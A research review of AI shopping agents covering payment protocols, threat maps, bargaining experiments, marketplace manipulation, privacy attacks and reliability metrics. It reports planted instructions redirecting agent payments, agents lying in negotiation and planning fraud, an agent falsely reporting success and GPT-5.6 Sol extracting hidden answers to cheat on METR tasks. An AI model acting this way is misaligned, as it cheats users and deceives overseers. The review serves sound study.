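Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can add safeguards after the agent has chosen a purchase. Under AP2, the user's wallet may send the Payment Mandate to the network and receive a token that works only for that purchase. The agent never needs the real card number, and a thief who copies the token can't use it at another shop. The payment message can also show the user's bank that an agent is involved. The bank may then ask the user to confirm the purchase, as it already does for some online purchases. If she doesn't realise that the shop is fraudulent, she will probably confirm.

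The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, is meant for purchases with no checkout page, such as paying for a single data request. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the agent sends a request to a server, which replies with the standard web code "402 Payment Required" and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. In early 2026, x402 had early adopters but was not yet a formal standard.

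This routine resembles Zscaler's fake licence page, where the agent also met an obstacle with payment instructions beside it. An agent that regularly pays such demands has less reason to suspect that a new one is fraudulent. Developers can combine x402 with AP2, whose documentation links to a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is absent. A mandate could then restrict whom the agent pays, which x402's basic exchange of request and payment does not do.

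None of these checks makes the seller deliver. The Agent Commerce Protocol, from the blockchain platform Virtuals, holds the buyer's money in escrow until an "evaluator" agent decides that the seller has delivered as promised. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker may then target the evaluator. The evaluator can at least inspect digital work, but for a physical product such as a kettle, it would have to rely on delivery records or the user's word, and a dishonest party could falsify either.

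### A wider map of the threats

Mao and colleagues reviewed academic papers, protocol documents and incident reports, and sorted the threats to agents in commerce into five groups. The kettle purchase can illustrate each of them.

| Group | What can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | An outsider corrupts the agent's decisions | A planted review makes it prefer a bad kettle |
| Transaction authorisation | The agent spends beyond what the user allowed | It pays 55 pounds |
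| Trust between agents | Another agent is dishonest or has a false identity | A fake shop's agent claims to represent a known brand |
| Market manipulation | Coordinated or similar agents distort a market | One person runs many false buyers to build up a shop's reputation |
| Regulatory compliance | Nobody clearly has the duty to identify customers or report suspicious payments | A payment company can't tell who is behind the agent |

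Most serious attacks cross from one group to another. Mao and colleagues listed the layers of a payment system, such as the model, its tools, the stored keys and the final settlement. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a failure in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there. They found 12 such routes. In the most familiar, planted text leads to a payment, as on the fake licence page, where a valid wallet and a correct transfer would have carried out a bad decision.

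The evidence for the 12 routes is uneven. Demonstrations directly support the route from planted text to a payment, but Mao and colleagues describe three others as more speculative, including collusion to cheat an escrow. They also had two people independently classify a sample of 30 cases. The two agreed well, but only 17 cases had labels from both, so this is a limited check on the scheme.

In discussing market manipulation, they identify a problem that no user's spending limit can solve. Many agents run on the same few models and may react alike to the same false signal. Each agent can stay within its permissions while their combined behaviour does serious harm. A seller whose altered picture fooled a popular model might sell a bad kettle to thousands of people, with every purchase under its signed limit. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the seller could not count on this, since the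 same model sometimes behaved very differently in different agents. But he could test the picture on the most widely used agents before putting the kettle on sale.

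## Bargaining with counterparties that deceive

A seller can get more of the user's money by bargaining, without forging a button or planting an instruction. The user's agent may reveal how much she is willing to pay, believe a false claim about the seller's costs, or accept his opening price without checking other sellers. In each case she pays more than she needed to, and a payment mandate doesn't prevent this if the price is within her limit.

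### Dividing the surplus

A reservation price is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $1.00 gap is the surplus, and the buyer and seller bargain over how to split it.

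At a price *p*, the buyer gains 2.00 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 1.00. If they settle at 1.95 dollars, the buyer gains 5 cents and the seller gains 95. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard benchmark for a fair division, is the price that maximises the product of the two gains. Here that price is 1.50 dollars, which gives each side 50 cents.

A seller who knows the buyer's limit can hold out for a price just below it, while a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can't tell how far the seller would come down. Game theory therefore predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus. This advantage also gives that side a reason to mislead. In one exchange between two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the seller could accept as little as $1.29 but offered $1.95, 51% more, as a "fair price".

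Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain over ten cheap groceries, with each model playing both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied which agents knew the other's limit and ran 320 negotiations per model.

The agents nearly always reached a deal, but the side that knew less got the larger share.

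| Model | Buyer's share of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without lying. Their average scores were between 1.01 and 1.26, close to the level for claims that are misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, which is slightly trusting. GPT-5.2 was the only judge and was also one of the five models tested.

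Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers moved the price and that the misleading claims were not credible enough to do so. Their figures contradict one passage in the paper, which says the credulous side lost out.

### Training an agent to bargain for profit

A business that sells through an agent has a strong incentive to train it for profit, so buyers can take little reassurance from how untrained models behave. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. Training the buyer shifted the price in the buyer's favour by about 0.45 of the surplus. Training the seller shifted it in the seller's favour by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the training method. In these negotiations the trained side knew both sides' limits, so after training the agents did profit from knowing more.

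With the more effective of the two methods, the average price rose above the untrained buyer's limit, so that buyer would have done better to walk away. Honesty scores also fell, by 0.35 for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although the researchers had never rewarded deception.

They also trained one model to bargain against itself in both roles. The resulting agents favoured the seller instead of splitting the gains evenly, and they closed fewer deals, which reduced the combined gains by up to 0.14 of the surplus. In a sample conversation, the trained agent's messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. Ordinary code that rejects any price above the user's limit would prevent such a net loss.

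The experiment used only one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents never met the same counterparty twice. It shows that rewarding profit alone can produce a less honest negotiator, but it doesn't show how a large commercial model would behave after similar training.

### When one side has the better agent

An agent can also lose to an honest counterparty that bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting them.

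Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to actual exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. The comparison between the models relies on simulated deals from the mixed runs.

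The *p*-values in the table give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Estimated advantage of Opus over Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as seller of the same item | 2.68 dollars higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer of the same item | 2.45 dollars lower | 0.015 |

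The median price was 12 dollars, so a difference of about 2.50 dollars is considerable. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38. The price estimates are less reliable than those from a fully randomised comparison, because the agents chose which deals to pursue. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers, some of its price advantage may have come from that rather than from better haggling.

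The participants did not seem to notice the inequality. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic describes the inequality as imperceptible, which is a little too strong for a sample of 28. But a user who sees only that her agent bought a lamp for 15 dollars cannot tell that a better agent would have paid 12.

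Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Project Deal tested unequal skill rather than malice. The participants were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and Anthropic writes that it did not make the market especially adversarial. Some agents still made things up. One, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and blamed a house move it had invented. If an agent made a similar false statement about the goods in a less friendly market, its user could face a dispute she did nothing to cause.

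### Accepting the first offer

Bargaining skill helps little if the agent never looks beyond the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer was satisfied only if the purchase included everything they had asked for.

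When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

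Bansal and colleagues also tested six versions of a business's description. One was honest, and each of the others used a different tactic: fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, mild planted instructions, or strong planted instructions.

| Model | Effect of the manipulative descriptions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except for the strong planted instruction in the restaurant market |
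| GPT-4o | Large; planted instructions often redirected every payment, and ordinary persuasion also worked |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Large; both were also especially open to fake credentials and invented popularity |
| Qwen3-14B | Unclear, because it completed few purchases |

An agent that resisted manipulation could still choose carelessly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best record in the table, but in some tests it accepted the first proposal it received every time. Across the models, the first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but their own figures show a ratio of only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

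These ratios measure how readily agents stop looking, not how much money their users lose. If the first offer is as good as the rest, the user loses nothing when the agent accepts it. But a dishonest seller who knows that agents tend to take the first offer can instantly send a poor one and win before an honest rival has answered. A developer could make this tactic harder by having the harness hold back all offers until several have arrived, though the agent might then favour whichever is listed first.

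No study seems to have repeated the timing test on newer models, but two have examined the order of options in a list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels that were all visible at once. Five of them, all small open models, chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of price or quality. The other 23 weighed the options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers' marketing cues affect shopping agents, found a strong bias towards whichever option came first. List position therefore still affects some agents, but neither result shows whether a current model would wait for a second offer.

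Kireyev also found that the choice of model affects what the user pays even when nobody deceives the model. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of 247 dollars a night, and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at 393 dollars. The more expensive rooms were often better, so paying more isn't necessarily a loss. But a user who gives no instructions about quality leaves that choice to the model, and a seller who knows which model she uses can set his prices accordingly.

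### Counterparties that ask for too much

Sellers also have reasons to ask questions. An estate agent needs to know how many bedrooms a buyer wants, and an insurer needs to know roughly what her possessions are worth. A dishonest seller can ask for more information than he needs and give a plausible reason. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants against service agents that did this over several turns of conversation.

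The assistant had access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, financial records and other files, and had to plan a holiday, buy a home or arrange insurance. The service agent could influence it only through conversation. Gomaa and colleagues prepared 864 attacks, 611 designed to extract private information and 253 designed to get the assistant to do something harmful or make a bad choice.

They sorted the private information into three kinds, following the theory of contextual integrity:

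- Information with no bearing on the task, such as the user's employer when she is planning a holiday, should stay private.
- Information that is related to the task but unnecessary, such as the dates of past trips, should also stay private.
- Information that the other side does need should go out only in general terms. An estate agent may learn that the buyer wants a room for visiting family, but not that her parents come every month from Vancouver.

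The last kind is difficult because the assistant has to rewrite the information instead of sharing or withholding it. Necessary and private details also tend to appear together. In one sample email, a woman lists what she wants in a first home, then mentions both partners' salaries, their savings, a contribution from her parents and an appointment at a fertility clinic. An assistant that passed on the savings and the contribution would give the seller a good idea of the most the couple would pay.

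Privacy attacks on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Models that were better at the planning task leaked more. The other attacks succeeded in 2% to 60% of cases. Most of these were attempts to sell the user something more expensive than she wanted, and others were attempts to misuse her email or cancel existing plans. In one attack, the service agent suggested that the assistant cancel the user's fertility and counselling appointments to make house-hunting less stressful.

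*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same test, counts a privacy attack as successful if the assistant discloses the targeted information during the conversation. The other attacks succeed if the assistant breaks the user's stated constraints, takes an action she didn't authorise, or deletes her existing plans. If the assistant resists, the service agent gives up on that attempt after a few turns. A real fraudster could keep trying, so the test may understate the risk.

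The results may also overstate the risk. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the scenarios, although the researchers checked them by hand, and people may reasonably disagree about how much detail an estate agent should have. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The low end of the range for harmful actions shows that at least one model already resisted nearly all of those attacks, but no model came close to that on privacy.

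### Fraud that the buyer can't detect

In some markets, buyers can't judge what they bought even after paying for it. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox seldom knows whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play both the experts and the customers in such a market.

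Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap repair cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive repair cost 6 and fixed either kind. The customer received 10 if the repair worked and nothing if it didn't, and she paid either way. She could instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6. An expert could cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.

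In a single round with no rules, experts with no particular instructions always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one, and all the customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, the experts lowered their prices and most customers came back, but the cheating continued. When customers couldn't identify experts from one round to the next, these experts planned the inadequate cheap repair for 99.8% of big problems. Human experts did so for 73% in an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same design.

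The customers considered the prices but not the incentives those prices gave the expert. This was clearest in a version of the single round where customers could see which repair they got, so the expert had to charge the matching price. Experts with no particular instructions charged an average of 4 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one. After costs, they earned 2 on the cheap repair and 1 on the expensive one, so customers should have expected the cheap repair every time. All the customers entered, even though the cheap repair would work only half the time, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 they could have by staying out.

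Even so, the AI customers often did better than people had. Over the 16 rounds with no rules and anonymous experts, they earned an average of 1.61 per round, compared with 1.21 for the human customers, largely because competition had driven prices down. A market full of fraud can still serve buyers tolerably if prices are low enough, although that may not satisfy a user whose car still doesn't work.

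Expert agents almost stopped doing inadequate repairs when they were instructed to care about fairness or about both sides' total payoff. This doesn't help a user much in practice, because the business writes its own agent's instructions. The user needs protection that works even when the counterparty would prefer to cheat.

### Verified identity

If a counterparty's identity were verified, the agent would know which person or company was behind it. The user could then complain, sue or refuse to deal with them again, and a marketplace could exclude them.

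How much control a user has over whom their agent meets depends on the setting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents; several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a marketplace; or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An agent that finds a kettle shop through a web search is in the third setting, where the user has the least control. The report lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

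An identity shows who made an offer but not whether the offer is honest. It is mainly useful for attaching consequences to a name, and something other than the identity has to provide those consequences.

### Reputation

Reputation is one source of consequences. In the 16-round markets, Erlei and Meub let some customers recognise experts they had dealt with before, which should have allowed them to avoid cheats. This raised customers' total income over the 16 rounds from 103 to 184 when the experts had no particular instructions, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when the experts were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Customers could have had 102 by staying out of the market. They kept returning to experts who had cheated them, as long as the price was low.

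Each customer in that experiment knew only her own history, so the results don't establish how public ratings would work. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop with public ratings, where buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o. A seller could make high-quality or low-quality goods and advertise either as high quality. The buyer learned the actual quality only after paying.

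The researchers questioned the sellers' agents about their intentions before the agents acted. All of the agents planned to cheat near the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. In 63.4% of cases, they showed that they intended to abandon a damaged reputation and return under a new name. Verified identity would block the change of name, but it would not stop sellers who are about to leave the market from cheating their last customers.

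### Warranties

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit. The platform set the prices, which gave a seller the following profit on each item:

- Selling a high-quality item honestly earned 4 dollars.
- Selling a low-quality item honestly earned 1 dollar.
- Selling a low-quality item as high quality earned 6 dollars.

The seller could put a warranty on a claim of high quality by depositing 8 dollars. A buyer who received a bad item could then pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. This turned the dishonest seller's profit of 6 dollars into a loss of 2 dollars, and the buyer's loss of 4 dollars into a gain of 3 dollars.

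The warranty deters cheating only if enough cheated buyers challenge the seller. If a fraction *q* of them do, the seller's average profit from cheating is 6 − 8*q* dollars, which is less than the honest profit of 4 dollars when *q* is more than one quarter. An agent might be more likely than a busy person to make a challenge, since doing so takes it little time.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
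|---|---|---|
| Sales of misdescribed goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Misdescribed goods fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides gained. However, each average comes from only five runs with one model, released in 2024. With ratings alone, the number of misdescribed goods varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.5.

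The researchers also pressured the sellers with messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. Warranties nearly eliminated cheating when the messages were about fees or debts, but they made little difference under the price war, with 8.0 misdescribed sales compared with 9.8 for ratings alone. With ratings alone, sellers cheated far less in all these tests than in the main experiment, possibly because they could exchange messages only in the pressure tests. Lei and colleagues treat their results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their size.

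A warranty also works only if someone can check the claim. In the simulation, every buyer learned an item's true quality for certain. The driver with the new gearbox doesn't know this, so she can't challenge the garage unless an independent mechanic inspects the old one. Erlei and Meub tested a stricter rule for these markets that required experts to fix the customer's problem. The rule brought every customer into the market and ruled out inadequate repairs, but selfish experts still charged for expensive repairs they hadn't done.

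None of these remedies helps with the overpriced kettle, because its seller may have made no false claim. The user's best protection is an agent that asks for a second price and does not tell the seller her limit of 40 pounds.

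## Why reliability lags capability

An agent that can ask for a second price may not do so every time. Most tests measure capability, usually as average success over a set of tasks. That average can rise while the agent still gets inconsistent results on the same task, fails when the user rewords a request, or gives no sign of which tasks it will fail.

### Success once in five tries and success in all five

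Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of buying the right kettle on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, called pass@5, is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. The chance that all five succeed, called pass^5, is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Researchers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for code generation, where automatic checks can pick out a working program from many attempts. A customer-service agent has to get each customer's case right the first time. An agent buying a kettle does too, because the user can't have it buy several and keep the best one.

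Both measures need repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, *τ-bench* estimates them for that task as follows, then averages over all tasks:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain only successes
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share that contain at least one success

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

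The 59% assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every errand. An agent that always succeeded on nine errands out of ten and always failed on the tenth would have a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 90%. A single-run score of 90% can't distinguish the two agents, but the second would be easier to use, because the user could learn which errand to do herself.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks.

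| Model | Succeeded at least once in 20 tries (pass@20) | Succeeded in all 20 (pass^20, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.81% | 11.75% |

The estimates in the last column are based on each task's success rate and can be higher than the share of tasks an agent completed in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.2 completed 44 tasks (8.7%) in all 20.

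Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.89%, although it ranked fifth on a single try, at 58.31%. A model with a 58% chance of success on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so Astra's successes must be concentrated in tasks it can do nearly every time.

Earlier agents also succeeded less often on every try than on a single try. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench result for GPT-4o on retail tasks, which was 61% on one try and 25% on all eight. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, a GPT-4o agent scored 22.22% on one try and 8.89% on all three.

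### How errors add up over a long task

A task has many steps, and an error in any one of them may spoil it. If each step has a 99% chance of success, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects them, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In an example from Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, a 95% chance of success at each step gives a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error.

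The result depends heavily on those assumptions. In every row of this table, the agent has a 1% chance of error at each of the 50 steps.

| What happens to the errors | Chance that the errand ends without an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| They never occur together in the same run, and the agent corrects none | 50% |
| They are independent, and the agent corrects none | 61% |
| They are independent, and the agent corrects half | 78% |
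| They are independent, and the agent corrects nine in ten | 95% |
| They all occur in the same few runs, and the agent corrects none | 99% |

The ability to correct errors therefore matters about as much as the error rate. A coding agent can run its program, see it fail and try again, so a long task with many small errors may still end well. But an agent that mistakes the landlord's letter for a newsletter and deletes it gets no error message, because the deletion itself worked. Some errors also can't be undone by the time the agent finds them, for example if it has already sent an email. An agent that falsely reports success, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*, may also keep the user from correcting the error herself.

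Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent misreads the user's request at the third step, the mistake stays in its context and affects every later step. A final check by the same model may start from the same misreading and approve the result. Because errors cluster this way, most runs in the last row of the table are clean and a few go badly wrong throughout.

Errors can also recur from one attempt to the next. A harness could sample three answers from the model before acting and take the majority. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake on the same errands every time, the majority would still be right only 90% of the time.

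*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, found such repeated mistakes. On the tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred across attempts. On those labelled "stop", Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, so it got each task right on all three attempts or wrong on all three. A majority vote would not have changed any of those results.

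### Measuring reliability separately from success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and defines twelve measures. The approach comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured reliability as several properties.

| Dimension | Question | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Five runs of every task |
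| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Reworded requests, tool failures with a 20% chance per call, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | The agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how bad are the results? | Another model, GPT-4o, looks for violations in the record of each run |

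Their formula for outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂* is the agent's success rate on each one. In their example, an airline's agent grants a refund in three of five identical requests and denies it in the other two. If granting it is correct, *p̂* is 0.6 and the task scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Five successes would score 1, and so would five failures, because the formula measures steadiness alone.

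Testing an erratic agent only five times tends to overestimate its consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average because some sets of five runs would, by chance, contain mostly successes or mostly failures. Outside readers also found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint, so its consistency figures may differ from those in the version published at the ICML conference.

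Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier check had found faults such as wrong answer keys, which would make a confident and correct agent look overconfident.

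The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not attacks, so a high score is not evidence that an agent can resist a hostile email. An agent could be perfectly consistent in falling for the same forgery, which would let an attacker count on it working.

### What improved and what hardly did

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

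**Calibration improved.** An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Earlier models were often far too confident, while the confidence of newer ones, especially Claude models, was closer to their real success rates. But on τ-bench all the agents remained severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved modestly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

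Newer models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to handle money. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall average because averaging could hide a disastrous run among many harmless ones.

**Consistency hardly improved.** Agents often failed a task they had completed in another run. They tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computation they used also varied widely, so a user who pays for computation might get very different bills for the same request.

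**Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved unevenly.** A well-calibrated agent can still lack this ability. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its confidence is right on average but useless for deciding which results to check. Newer models got somewhat better at telling the two apart on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent ones got worse. Even on τ-bench, the gain had little practical value, because for most models, keeping only the most confident answers was no better than choosing answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 beat random choice, and they did so modestly.

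Most models were robust to failed tools and altered data formats, so those tests no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones. Reworded requests still caused problems, particularly on GAIA.

The study's method may make the newer models look less consistent than they are. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where they could. Even at zero, small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the researchers left those on their default settings. Most of the reasoning models in the study are from 2025 and 2026, so part of the lack of progress in consistency could come from comparing older models with the randomness turned off to newer ones with it left on.

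The study also used a single harness for each set of tasks, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Its findings about which properties improved are more useful than any ranking of the models.

### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

Separate evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that gives agents software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts the model will succeed four times in five. Agents usually finish the tasks faster than a person would.

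METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Solving for *t* gives the formula that METR (2026) states in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 80%, the expression in brackets is one quarter. The flatter the curve, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% one.

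Metavert lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the ratios are calculated from the rounded figures.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
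| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

Someone who needs four successes in five can therefore hand over only tasks much shorter than the headline figure. Extrapolating the curve for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of between three and four minutes, if the curve holds at higher success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

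Even a perfectly consistent agent would have a gap between its horizons if it could do some two-hour tasks and not others. *Beyond pass@1* objects that the horizon can't distinguish such an agent from an erratic one. METR's page gives a partial answer for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. So the gap reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task.

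METR also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so on this measure reliable performance lags by a fairly steady interval. Metavert puts METR's current doubling time at about 129 days. At that rate, a horizon four to ten times shorter than today's 50% horizon would reach it in roughly 9 to 14 months. This is more optimistic than the findings of Rabanser and colleagues but compatible with them, because an agent's success rate on hour-long tasks can rise to 80% while the agent remains erratic on the tasks it hasn't mastered.

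The numbers need several caveats:

- METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, which covers the 50% figure for Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert. When it released the set in January, METR (2026) had already said that it contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.
- Some agents cheat. METR (2026), in its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As Metavert reports, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success. METR regarded neither figure as robust.
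- The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Above that it rose steadily. Most of the gaps in the table lie in the upper range, so they probably do represent harder tasks.
- The tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, with success criteria that a program can check. Clearing an inbox has no such criteria.

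In November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

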